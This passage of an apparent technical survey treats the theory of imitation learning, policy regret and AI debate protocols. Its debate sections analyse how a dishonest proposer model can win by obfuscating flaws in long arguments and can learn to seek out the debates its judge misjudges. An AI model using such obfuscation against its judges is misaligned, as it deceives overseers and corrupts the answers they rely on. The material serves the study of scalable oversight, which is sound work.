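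The size of the effect agrees with the general bound that Rohatgi and colleagues prove. Let $W$ be the largest factor by which the demonstrator's probability for a token can exceed a policy's, which is 10 in the example. The approximation factor of next-token training is of order $(H\ln W)/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. A developer can avoid the division by $\delta$ by training several policies on separate portions of the data and choosing among them with a more careful test. If the developer also knows the demonstrator's token probabilities, as when a small model imitates a large one, mixing these into the loss removes the dependence on $W$ and leaves a factor of order $H$, up to logarithms.

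The length drops out again under a stricter measure of the shortfall. Foster and colleagues show that next-token training has no extra dependence on $H$ if the class contains a policy close to the demonstrator in chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of the demonstrator's probabilities to the policy's. One rare disaster can make this average enormous. For policy A it is roughly $10^{996}$, while for policy B it is only 0.22 above the value for a perfect copy. The stricter guarantee is therefore compatible with choosing policy B, because under this measure being right on almost every question does not offset policy A's rare disaster.

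### A constant factor in principle

The demonstrations do contain enough information to avoid the growth. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a method from statistics called the $\rho$-estimator, which compares policies on whole answers. For each pair of policies and each answer $y$, it computes the ratio $x$ of the probabilities they give to $y$ and converts it to the score

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\sqrt{1/x} - 1}{\sqrt{1/x} + 1}.$$

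The score lies between $-1$ and 1, and a negative score favours the first policy. The method chooses the policy whose total score against its strongest rival is lowest.

In the example, policy A is more likely than policy B to produce the engineer's answer on 9,999 questions out of 10,000, and it scores about $-0.05$ on each. On the remaining question it scores 1, the worst possible. Its average is still about $-0.05$, so it easily beats policy B. Under the log loss, the same failure counted as 2,300. With this method, the approximation factor is a constant that does not depend on $H$, and performance is as good as before when the class contains the demonstrator.

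Its disadvantage is that it is hard to compute, because the developer has to find the strongest rival for every candidate. The score of an answer also depends on all its tokens together, so it doesn't split into a sum that training can process token by token. Such a sum makes next-token training practical but also makes the growth unavoidable. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that chooses the policy for each step using only the demonstrator's behaviour up to that step has an approximation factor of order $H$ in the worst case, even with unlimited data. This includes any objective that sums a separate loss for each step.

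Two features of the proof limit how far it applies to real systems. It uses a class with a separate policy for each step, while language models use the same weights for every token. The shortfall in its example is also only $2^{-H}$, which for $H = 1{,}000$ is so small that multiplying it by 1,000 makes no practical difference. So the theorem rules out a length-free guarantee for next-token objectives in general, but it does not show that a shortfall of 0.0001 must grow under all of them. Under the ordinary log loss, growth does occur at shortfalls of that size.

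Rohatgi and colleagues proved a limit on efficient algorithms for a simplified language model, in which each token's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Their result assumes that a problem called learning parities with noise is as hard as cryptographers believe. In this problem, a learner sees random strings of bits, each labelled by whether certain hidden positions contain an odd number of ones, and must recover the rule even though some labels are wrong. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve an approximation factor of $e^{(\ln H)^{1-c}}$ for any $c > 0$ when the model has at least as many features as steps. The result applies even to learners that may return a policy from outside the class, but not to learners that can see the demonstrator's probabilities.

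Factors of this kind grow more slowly than any fixed power of $H$, so the theorem does not rule out a factor like $\sqrt{H}$. In the case above, such a factor would reduce the possible loss of reward from 32% to about 6%. For models with only two possible tokens, an algorithm that handles the sequence in chunks reaches a factor of order $H^{2/3}$, for a possible loss of 10%. But its running time is exponential in roughly $H^{2/3}$, so 1,000 steps would take time on the order of $e^{100}$.

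All these results assume that the shortfall over complete sequences is small, and it is not clear that this holds for real language models. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether this measure is meaningful for pretraining. Small differences between a model and the people who wrote its training text add up over a long document, so the squared distance between their distributions over complete documents is probably near its maximum of 2. In that case the guarantee is empty for any approximation factor.

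### Consulting the demonstrator

Another weakness of plain copying is that the training examples show only situations the engineer got into. Once the assistant slips, it may face situations she never met. Suppose each action in a 1,000-action job earns one unit only if the assistant has never left the engineer's path. If it has a 0.01% chance of leaving the path at each step, it loses about 48 units on average. The expected loss grows with the square of the job's length, because a longer job gives the assistant more chances to slip and each slip spoils more of the job.

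The loss is much smaller if slips are recoverable. Foster and colleagues define the recoverability parameter $\mu$ as the most reward that one departure from the demonstrator's action can lose, if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A wrong entry in a draft might lose ten steps of reward to rework, so $\mu = 10$. Concrete poured in the wrong place might lose all the remaining reward.

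Recoverability only helps if the assistant learns how to recover, and for that it needs the engineer's advice on its own mistakes. An algorithm called DAgger collects that advice as follows:

1. The assistant works through a job with its current policy.
2. The engineer notes what she would have done in each situation the assistant reached.
3. The developer adds her notes to the training data, retrains the assistant and repeats.

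If the final policy deviates from her advice in a share $\varepsilon'$ of the situations it reaches itself, its total loss is at most $\mu H \varepsilon'$. With $\mu = 10$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.01\%$, the loss on a 1,000-action job is at most 1 unit instead of 48.

The bound holds whether or not the class contains the engineer's policy, but $\varepsilon'$ can differ from the error rate on her own situations, because her drafts are tidy and the assistant's may be messy in ways its class handles badly. If the best achievable $\varepsilon'$ were 5%, the bound would allow a loss of 500 units. So consulting the demonstrator fixes the growth in loss only if slips are recoverable and the class contains a policy that follows her advice well in the situations the assistant gets itself into.

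When the class does contain the demonstrator, consulting her is less useful than researchers had thought. Foster and colleagues prove that if the policies use the same weights at every step, no method of querying the demonstrator improves on plain copying for all classes. Queries can still help in particular cases. One of their examples is a two-step job in which the demonstrator's behaviour at the first step is very complicated. Plain copying needs a great many demonstrations to learn that behaviour, but an assistant that can ask questions can skip it and learn the much simpler rule for putting things right at the second step. Foster and colleagues mention misspecification, the usual name for a demonstrator outside the class, as a reason why queries might help more in practice, but they leave its interaction with the horizon to later work.

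### Practising without the demonstrator

A demonstrator may be unavailable for questions, and the assistant may be unable to follow her advice. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) considers learners that have recorded demonstrations and can practise in the environment, but cannot ask the demonstrator questions. Its examples come mostly from robotics. A self-driving car may be unable to read the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a humanoid robot has different joints from the person it imitates. Such a learner cannot avoid every mistake, so it needs practice to find out which ones are serious.

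In principle, a learner that already knows how the environment responds to each action doesn't need practice. Such a learner can hold a tournament between policies and come within about three times the shortfall, where the shortfall is measured by how differently the best policy and the demonstrator distribute their time over situations and actions. Like the $\rho$-estimator, this method needs few demonstrations but is not practical for large classes of policies.

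Practical methods use inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm repeatedly looks for a reward function that scores the demonstrator above the learner, then trains the learner to earn more of that reward. Searching the whole environment for good behaviour can take exponentially long, so the developer starts each practice run from a situation in the recorded demonstrations. Earlier proofs that this works assumed that the learner's policy class contained the demonstrator's policy. Without that assumption, the method can fail. A robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never reach that point, or it may bring a peg close to a hole but lack the dexterity to insert it.

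Espinosa-Dice and colleagues replace the old assumption with a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. Roughly, it limits how much more an unrestricted policy could improve on the learner's behaviour than the best policy in the class could, in situations the demonstrator reaches and under any reward function. Under this condition the loss no longer grows with the square of the horizon. They also prove that it helps to start practice from situations that the best policy in the class would reach, even if the demonstrator never would. That policy is unknown in advance, so they use other recorded data, such as demonstrations by less skilled performers, and report improvements in several simulated control tasks. Like DAgger's condition, theirs concerns what the class can do in particular situations, so a developer cannot tell whether it holds from the size of the network.

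### Learning from reward alone

Now suppose there is no demonstrator, and the assistant learns how well it did only at the end of each job. In agnostic policy learning, the goal is to find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in a given class. Each policy is judged by the reward it would be expected to earn doing the whole job itself, so this objective counts the later effects of early mistakes.

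Finding a good policy is harder when each job is a long sequence of actions. When every answer was a separate round, Hedge could choose among $N = |\Pi|$ policies with regret proportional to $\sqrt{\ln N}$, because the developer could use one verdict to score all of them. A job done by one policy may give no information about the others, since they would have reached different situations. The developer can always try each policy many times, which takes about $|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ jobs to find one within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For some policy classes, no method can do much better.

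Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, introduced a measure of how hard a class is in this sense. Take any environment in which each action has a fixed result, and count the different combinations of situation and action that the policies in the class can reach at a given step. The spanning capacity is the largest such count over all steps and all environments of this kind. Suppose a job consists of 50 yes-or-no choices:

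| Policy class | Spanning capacity |
|---|---|
| Follow the standard procedure, with an exception in at most one situation | 51 |
| The same, with exceptions in at most two situations | 1,276 |
| Every possible sequence of 50 choices | $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$ |

A class can contain a huge number of policies and still have a small spanning capacity. If there are a billion situations, there are a billion policies that each make an exception in just one of them, but any single job involves at most 50 situations.

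Learning can take many trials when the capacity $\mathfrak{C}$ is large, because the whole reward may be in just one of the reachable places. Each job visits only one place at the final step, so the learner may have to try most of them, which gives a lower limit of order $\mathfrak{C}/\varepsilon^2$ trials. If the developer has a simulator that can restart a job from any situation already seen, about $H\mathfrak{C}/\varepsilon^2$ trials are enough, apart from a factor of $\ln|\Pi|$. Developers come fairly close to having such a simulator when they can save and restore an agent in a datacentre, but not when the job is a building project.

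Without restarts, a small capacity is not enough to make learning feasible. Jia and colleagues construct an environment that randomly assigns each job to one of $2^{2H}$ combination locks, each of which opens only after a long series of correct actions. The learner almost never meets the same lock twice, so it cannot work out a combination by trial and error. For one class with a capacity of about $2^{\sqrt{H}\log H}$, learning to a very fine accuracy takes a number of jobs exponential in $H$. They show that learning is feasible if the capacity is small and every policy agrees with one of a few core policies in all but a small number of situations.

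### An expert who can finish from anywhere

Li shows that if the senior engineer's own policy is in the class, the assistant can get around these limits by asking her how good each option is instead of trying them all. An algorithm called AggreVaTe stops the assistant at a random step, asks the engineer how much reward she would expect to earn after each possible action, and raises the weight of the policies whose choices she rates highly, as Hedge does. It needs on the order of $H^2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ jobs, regardless of the spanning capacity. For the class of all sequences of 50 choices, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and a $\delta$ of 1%, that is about ten million jobs, ignoring constants, whereas learning without her would take more than $10^{15}$.

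If the expert's policy is outside the class, the advantage can disappear. For any capacity $\mathfrak{C}$ up to $2^H$, Li describes a class of that capacity and an expert outside it for which every algorithm needs either about $\mathfrak{C}$ trials in a simulator or about $\mathfrak{C}$ questions to the expert. Learning is therefore infeasible for large $\mathfrak{C}$, even though the best policy in the class earns as much reward as the expert, which makes the shortfall in reward zero. Li only outlines the proof.

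An expert's advice can be accurate but useless. Suppose an assistant makes 20 yes-or-no design choices, which lead to one of about a million designs, and then finishes the design with one of two calculation methods. The engineer advising it always knows which method is right. Each policy in the assistant's class aims for one particular design and always uses the standard method, which is correct for only one of the million. When the assistant asks about an early choice, the engineer truthfully replies that both options are equally good, because she can finish any design correctly. Her answers don't help the assistant find the one design its class can finish, so it has to check designs one at a time, half a million on average.

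AggreVaTe's proof breaks down in this case at the step that uses the assumption about the class. The Hedge part of the algorithm scores every policy in the situations the assistant reached. If the engineer's policy is in the class, some policy does as well as she does in all those situations. But a policy that succeeds only on its own path scores poorly when the assistant has taken another path, even if it would have earned the full reward doing the job from the start.

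### Ordinary regret and policy regret

The same problem affects any regret bound for a deployed assistant whose earlier answers influence later rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret as a better measure for such cases. Let the loss in round $t$ depend on all the policies the assistant has used so far, written $\ell_t(\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_t)$. The two kinds of regret differ only in the comparator's term:

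$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_t) - \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_{t-1},\pi),$$

$$R^{\mathrm{pol}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_t) - \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi,\ldots,\pi).$$

Ordinary regret evaluates the comparator one round at a time on the learner's history, whereas policy regret evaluates it on the history it would have produced by acting from the beginning. The two are equal if earlier answers don't affect later losses.

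Suppose that the firm's staff copy the assistant's answers into a shared project file, and that a false answer taints the next ten rounds because the staff build on it. If the assistant answers falsely in 1% of rounds, independently, a round escapes taint only if the previous ten answers were all true. The tainted share is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. A comparator with the same dishonesty rate would also taint about 9.6% of rounds if it did the work itself, but ordinary regret counts none of this against it, because nobody ever acted on its answers. The share rises quickly if the taint lasts longer:

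| Dishonesty rate | Rounds tainted if each falsehood affects the next 10 | Rounds tainted if each affects the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% |

Ordinary regret can even favour the more harmful policy. Suppose the loss is 1 for every round that is tainted or contains a false answer, and 0.25 for declining, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.75. Suppose also that the class contains a hasty policy and a cautious one. The hasty policy answers every question and gives a false answer 1% of the time. The cautious policy declines 5% of questions and gives a false answer to 0.1%. In a tainted round both lose 1. In any other round the hasty policy loses 0.01 on average and the cautious one loses 0.0135. The hasty policy therefore looks better whatever has happened before, and a learner with low ordinary regret will settle on it.

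If each policy handled every round itself, the hasty one would lose about 10.5% per round and the cautious one about 2.3%. A learner that has settled on the hasty policy has almost no ordinary regret, but its policy regret is about 8 percentage points per round. Low policy regret would bring the learner's loss close to 2.3%, but not below it, because the cautious policy also asserts falsehoods and taints its own later rounds.

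Another remedy keeps ordinary regret and changes the loss. If the loss for each false answer also covers the ten rounds it taints, the hasty policy's loss is about 11% per round and the cautious policy's is about 2.4%, so a low-regret learner will choose the cautious one. Christiano's derivation similarly assigns all the loss from a falsehood to the step that caused it. But the overseer must then know, when judging an answer, how far a falsehood will spread. The regret limit also grows in proportion to the largest possible loss, so Hedge's limit for a million policies and a million questions rises from 2,630 to about 28,900.

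Whether low policy regret is achievable depends on how long a policy's effects last. If they last at most a fixed number of rounds, Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to convert any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret. The learner keeps the same policy for a whole block of rounds, so the previous policy can affect only that fixed number of rounds at the start of each block. Longer blocks reduce the share of affected rounds but leave the learner with fewer comparisons between policies. If ordinary regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the best block length gives a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. After a million rounds, ignoring constants, the average regret per round is 0.01 instead of 0.001.

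If the effects can last forever, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. Suppose the assistant's first answer settles where the foundations go, one of two positions ruins every later round, and nothing known beforehand indicates which. A policy in the class that chooses the right position has no loss, but a learner that must guess loses everything half the time, and no later verdict can help it. The low-stakes assumption excludes such cases by requiring that no small number of decisions can matter that much.

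## Debate between players from restricted classes

The debate safety case relies on two AI systems that argue before a judge, a proposer that defends an answer and a critic that attacks it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that developers train models this way and reward the winner at the loser's expense. Each player then has a reason to lead the judge to the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge only has to settle one small question. If the engineering firm's assistant claims that a footbridge design meets the building code, the critic may reply that the calculation leaves out wind load, and the judge only has to check whether it does.

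Debate involves two policy classes, one for the proposer and one for the critic, and either can lack policies it needs. Gaps in the critic's class can not only add a few errors but also make dishonesty the best policy for the proposer to learn.

### What two low-regret learners approach

Write $u(a,b)$ for the probability that proposer policy $a$ wins against critic policy $b$. Suppose that the proposer wins $W$ of $T$ debates in expectation, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the mixtures of policies that the proposer and the critic used over the whole run. If their regrets are at most $R_P$ and $R_C$, then

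$$T\max_{a \in \Pi_P} u(a,\bar q) \le W + R_P, \qquad W \le T\min_{b \in \Pi_C} u(\bar p,b) + R_C.$$

Adding the two inequalities and dividing by $T$ gives

$$\max_{a \in \Pi_P} u(a,\bar q) - \min_{b \in \Pi_C} u(\bar p,b) \le \frac{R_P+R_C}{T}.$$

The left side is the amount the proposer could gain by switching to its best policy plus the amount the critic could gain by switching to its best policy. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved in 1999 that average play approaches an equilibrium as this sum falls towards zero. The maximum and the minimum range only over policies that the players can adopt, so the learners approach an equilibrium of this restricted game. The regret bounds give no information about how either player would fare against a policy outside the two classes.

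The result also covers only average play. A developer who wants the guarantee would have to deploy a randomly chosen version from those saved during training, since the latest version may be far from the average.

In a real debate a strategy may be a whole argument, so the number $N$ of strategies is very large. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, give an algorithm whose regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ and whose running time per round does not depend on $N$. It uses an optimization routine to find the best reply to the opponent's past play, with some random noise added. They also assume that a small hidden set of strategies beats all the others whatever the opponent does. The algorithm finds good strategies in that set by starting from one strategy and adding best replies.

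One example of a hidden set is the set of grammatical sentences. A misleading argument can be grammatical, so finding this set is not the same as finding the honest strategies. The optimization routine can also return only strategies in the class.

### A game with a missing critic

Suppose the proposer can make an honest argument or an obfuscated one, which supports a false answer and hides the flaw in excessive detail. The critic can let the argument pass or find the flaw. The table shows the proposer's chance of winning. The honest argument wins only 80% of the time because the judge sometimes fails to follow it.

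| | Critic passes | Critic finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Obfuscated argument | 1 | 0 |

If the proposer obfuscates in a share $p$ of debates, it wins $0.8+0.2p$ of the time against a critic who passes and $0.8-0.8p$ of the time against one who looks for the flaw and finds it. If $p$ is above zero, the critic therefore prefers to look, and the proposer would then do better with the honest argument. So $p$ is zero in every equilibrium. The critic must still look for flaws at least 20% of the time, because otherwise the proposer would win more often by obfuscating than the 80% it wins with the honest argument.

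Low regret is nearly as good as equilibrium here. The honest argument always earns 0.8, so the gap in the last inequality is at least $0.8p$. If both players run Hedge over two policies for a million debates, each has regret at most 589. The proposer therefore uses the obfuscated argument in at most about 1,470 of the million debates.

Suppose the critic's class doesn't include the flaw-finder. The critic then always passes, and obfuscation wins every time. In the only equilibrium, every answer is false, yet both players have zero regret because the proposer is using its best policy and the critic has no other policy. Low regret now limits how often the proposer can be honest. Each honest argument adds 0.2 to its regret, so a proposer with a regret of 589 can make at most about 2,900 honest arguments in a million.

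When the critic finds flaws only some of the time, the outcome switches abruptly between these two cases. If the critic's best policy finds the flaw with probability $f$, obfuscation wins with probability $1-f$. At $f=0.25$ the proposer does better by being honest, so the equilibrium dishonesty rate is zero. At $f=0.15$ obfuscation wins 85% of the time, and the dishonesty rate is 100%. For a single learner, a shortfall in the class raised the dishonesty rate by the same amount, but in debate a small shortfall in the critic can raise it from zero to 100%. The debate safety case therefore needs a global equilibrium, in which no player has a better policy outside the class.

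A better judge lowers the share of obfuscated arguments in which the critic must find the flaw. If the honest argument won 99% of the time, that share would only have to exceed 1%.

### Obfuscated arguments

A restricted class may contain no player who can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that, when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. An equally expert opponent knew that the conclusion was wrong but could not point to the faulty step.

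*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a cleaner example with prime numbers. Let $x$ be the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that $x$ is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest proposer claims that $x$ is prime, splits the numbers from 2 to $x-1$ into intervals, and claims of each interval that it contains no factor of $x$. At least one of those claims is false, but the critic would have to factor $x$ to identify a false one, so no critic with a realistic amount of computation has the flaw-finding policy.

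Barnes and Christiano did not think that a judge could simply distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can also be long. Whether a long argument is honest or dishonest, almost any step the judge checks turns out to be correct. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw. Random checks would do this if the argument is short, or if its conclusion could be false only when many of its steps are false. Later protocols build on the second condition.

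### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, the second player estimates how likely each of the prover's $q$ sub-claims is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks the sub-claim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. At each level, the prover is rewarded for correctly predicting the direction in which the estimator's earlier probability disagrees with its new ones, in proportion to the size of the disagreement. At the bottom level, the judge's verdict replaces the estimator's probabilities.

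Suppose exactly one of ten sub-claims is false and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover cannot deliberately choose the false one, so it probably picks a true one, on which the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error falls to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from a flaw it cannot locate. In the two-by-two game, a policy that assigns every step a small chance of being false would replace the missing column, and such a policy is much easier to obtain.

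The theorem still relies on a class assumption. It states that for every prover policy there is a good estimator that can call the prover's policy as a subroutine. Irving, one of the paper's authors, explained in an online discussion that the argument requires the estimator to know what the prover knows, and fails if the prover is a much stronger or very different model.

The proof that such an estimator exists is itself a regret argument. It starts with an estimator that gives equal probability to every combination of answers. Whenever one of the prover's tests distinguishes the estimator's probabilities from the truth with an advantage of at least $\delta$, a step of gradient descent corrects them. The comparator is the truth, which has no loss, while the estimator loses at least $\delta$ at each step. The regret bound for gradient descent therefore limits the number of steps to about $9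 \cdot 2^q/\delta^2$, or 7,200 for three sub-claims and a $\delta$ of 0.1. When the steps end, none of the prover's tests has an advantage of $\delta$ or more.

This regret bound has no shortfall because its comparison set contains every assignment of probabilities, including the true one. But nobody can run the procedure without already knowing the true answers, since each correction uses them. The bound proves that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not whether training on verdicts would find one.

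The estimator may also need far more computation than the prover. Let $h$ be the number of levels, $n$ the length of the question and $\eta$ the reward that the prover can still gain unfairly. The size of the estimator is then of order

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,h^2}{\eta^2}.$$

To guarantee correct answers on all but $5\varepsilon$ of questions, $\eta$ must be as small as $\varepsilon/s^{h+1}$, where $s$ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its sub-claims. With three sub-claims ($q = 3$), ten levels ($h = 10$), $s = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the bound is about $10^{13}$ calls to the prover's policy, leaving out the factor $n$ and the constant. The complete argument has only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ steps at the bottom. If $s^2 < q$, the bound grows more slowly with depth than the complete argument does, but it starts out so much larger that it becomes the smaller of the two only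 in very deep debates. The bound is for the worst case, and a trained estimator might need far fewer calls.

### What happens when an argument is unstable

The number $s$ comes from the stability condition. An argument is $s$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $s\varepsilon$. An earlier version used conditional probabilities in this definition, and its main theorem was wrong. The three co-authors who joined later found the mistake and fixed it in the July 2026 revision.

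Without stability, an honest prover can lose. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims all being true. A dishonest estimator can call the conclusion false and still give each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true. Each of these probabilities is nearly correct, so the prover cannot show that any single one is far off.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety, because an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even without stability. This guarantee limits the prover's average reward over many questions, but not how many false answers it gives. If all honest arguments on some topic are unstable, an honest prover may earn no more reward than one that guesses, and training then gives the prover no reason to be honest on that topic. In that case, the protocol is safe only if the developer notices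 the low reward and refuses to use the answers.

Barnes admired the formal work but did not think it should change opinions much about whether obfuscation is a problem. In her view, the difficulty had always been telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not do that.

### Checking one sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. The proposer splits a claim into sub-claims, states which are true, and combines them by a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote. The critic first works out how sensitive the argument is, and the proposer loses if the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit. Otherwise, the critic picks one sub-claim at random and the players repeat the process on it until they reach a claim the judge can check.

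The critic gives each sub-claim a weight $t_i \ge 0$ so that every set of sub-claims whose reversal would flip the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity $s$ is the smallest possible sum of the weights. Using weights with this sum, the critic picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/s$. If the conclusion is false, correcting the false sub-claims would flip it, so their total weight is at least 1, and the critic picks one of them with probability at least $1/s$. After $h$ levels, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least $s^{-h}$.

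Suppose that at each of five levels the proposer cites 99 papers, and a majority of the papers decides the claim. If the proposer reports that 66 of them support the claim, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported for the conclusion to be false. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9.

| Papers said to support the claim | Sensitivity | Chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Debates needed to catch it with 99% probability |
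|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 | 1.98 | 1 in 30 | about 140 |
| 66 of 99 | 3.88 | 1 in 882 | about 4,060 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 in 312 million | about 1.4 billion |

Checking everything would take about 9.5 billion verdicts. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if the judge only answers questions and the players cannot look inside the judgement. In the middle row, any method that is right 99% of the time needs at least about 860 verdicts.

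This protocol requires much less of the critic, which has to understand how the argument fits together but need not know which sub-claims are true. Honesty is also a dominant strategy on every question, not just on average, meaning that it is the best policy whatever the other player does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's winning reply may depend on the prover it faces.

The proposer must still find an argument of low sensitivity and answer all of its sub-claims correctly. The protocol leaves little room for small lapses in honesty, because a lie in the middle row loses only one debate in 882. A mostly honest proposer that loses one debate in 500 through slips would win less often than the liar. If the developer requires the proposer to win all 4,060 debates, even a proposer that loses one debate in 10,000 through slips would fail about a third of the time.

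### When the debaters have to learn what convinces the judge

All of these protocols assume that the players already know how to play. Lechner and colleagues instead treat debate as online learning. In each round the proposer gives a yes-or-no answer, the players exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The players know that the judge's rule belongs to a given class, but not which rule it is, and they never see the correct answers. A mistake is a round in which the proposer's answer is wrong.

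The correct answer always has an argument that no reply can defeat, if the proposer can find it. Call a round irrefutable if the proposer uses such an argument, and let $U$ be the number of irrefutable rounds. A critic cannot win those, so its regret is its number of losses minus $U$. The proposer could have won every round, so its regret is simply its number of losses. Then

$$\text{mistakes} \le R_P + R_C.$$

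The proof starts from the fact that irrefutable rounds contain no mistakes, so there are at most $T-U$ mistakes. Exactly one player loses each round, so $T$ equals the proposer's losses plus the critic's, and subtracting $U$ gives the sum of their regrets. For example, if 900 of 1,000 rounds are irrefutable and the critic loses 930, the proposer's regret is 70, the critic's is 30, and there are at most 100 mistakes.

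This regret compares the critic with one who refutes everything that can be refuted, even if the critic's own class contains no such policy. In the two-by-two game without the flaw-finder, the critic has no regret within its class but a regret of 1 per debate on this measure. For a restricted class, the bound on mistakes is therefore the two in-class regrets plus the shortfalls of both classes.

Researchers usually train each debater to minimise its losses. But a proposer with irrefutable arguments can beat any critic in every round. Every critic policy then has the same worst-case loss, so minimising that loss does not favour a good critic over a useless one.

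Lechner and colleagues show the consequences with a single question asked repeatedly. The proposer chooses one of two answers and one of two arguments. The judge always rules for the correct answer if the proposer uses the sound argument, and for whatever answer the critic supports if the proposer uses the other. The proposer picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps the pair while it wins, and discards it when it loses.

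A critic who always agrees with the proposer is optimal by worst-case loss. Against this critic, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument wins every round and never changes. The proposer starts this way a quarter of the time, so the expected number of mistakes is at least $T/4$. Its expected losses are at most 1.5, so a log of verdicts would make it look as if it had mastered the question. A critic who minimises regret always argues the opposite, and the proposer then loses with every combination except the correct answer with the sound argument. It loses 1.5 rounds on average, so it makes at most 1.5 mistakes in expectation. This better critic was available, but minimising worst-case loss failed to select it.

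Minimising worst-case regret is not always enough either. In another example, the judge's first verdict on one question reveals the answer, whatever the players argue. All the other questions have easy answers, but the proposer has to guess which argument will convince the judge, so its worst-case regret is $T/2$ whatever it does. A proposer that always flips a coin on the revealing question is therefore still optimal by this criterion. If that question comes up every time, half its answers are wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Opponents need not do this badly, because a proposer that remembers the first verdict is also optimal and makes at most one mistake.

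Cooperating debaters choose the argument and the reply together to learn as much as possible from the verdict. For these learners, Lechner and colleagues define a debate learning dimension $d$, a counterpart of the Littlestone dimension, and prove that it equals the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic pair can guarantee. They suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. But this training assumes that both models aim for the right answer, and developers turned to debate largely because they could not assume that.

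### Misjudged rounds

If the judge gives a wrong verdict in at most $k$ rounds, the number of mistakes in debate can rise to order $kd$, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension, while the best ordinary online learner makes only $k$ mistakes plus terms of order $\sqrt{kd}+d$.

A verdict gives information only about the arguments the players used. In the construction of Lechner and colleagues, there is one question, and its answer is either no, or yes with exactly one of $4d$ arguments able to prove it. The players can test two arguments per round. If $d = 10$ and the verdicts are correct, they need 20 rounds to test all 40 arguments, and they make 10 mistakes if they alternate between yes and no while testing. If the judge may wrongly reject the winning argument five times, they have to test every argument six times, which takes up to 120 rounds and 60 mistakes. A cleverer strategy helps only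 a little, because the lower bound here is about 50 mistakes.

Order $kd$ also suffices. The learner can run $4k$ copies of the best algorithm for correct verdicts, answer by majority vote, and let one randomly chosen copy conduct each debate and learn from the verdict. Since $k$ wrong verdicts can affect at most $k$ copies, the expected number of mistakes is at most $16kd$.

Wrong verdicts can do damage even when they come at random times. In another example, the answer is the same for every question, and a random pair of arguments gets the correct verdict three quarters of the time. Majority voting over past verdicts then makes fewer than nine mistakes in expectation, however long the run. But if the judge errs in a random third of rounds and always favours the wrong answer in those rounds, correct verdicts become exactly as common as wrong ones ($\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}=\tfrac{1}{2}$),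 so the players learn nothing and are wrong half the time. Errors that favoured neither side would not have this effect. If the judge reversed a random third of its verdicts, 58% would still be correct, and majority voting would work.

### A class without the true judge

In all of these results, the players' class of judging rules contains the real one. The results can also be applied to a class without it by using the rule in the class that agrees best with the real judge and counting each disagreement as a misjudged round. The players see the same verdicts either way, so the $16kd$ bound applies if that rule disagrees with the real verdicts in only $k$ rounds.

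But the bound counts mistakes against the answers that the substitute rule supports, and those may be wrong. Suppose the correct answer is yes, only argument 17 proves it, and argument 17 works under no rule in the class. Players who test only the arguments that could work under some rule in their class never try it. Every verdict they receive is no, which agrees with the rule that the answer is always no. So the number of misjudged rounds is zero, even though the players are wrong in every round. The players' beliefs about the judge are missing an argument, much as the critic's class was missing the flaw-finder.

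The number $k$ also depends on which debates the players hold. A rule that differs from the judge on only 1% of possible debates may differ on nearly all the debates that take place if the proposer has learned to seek out that 1%.

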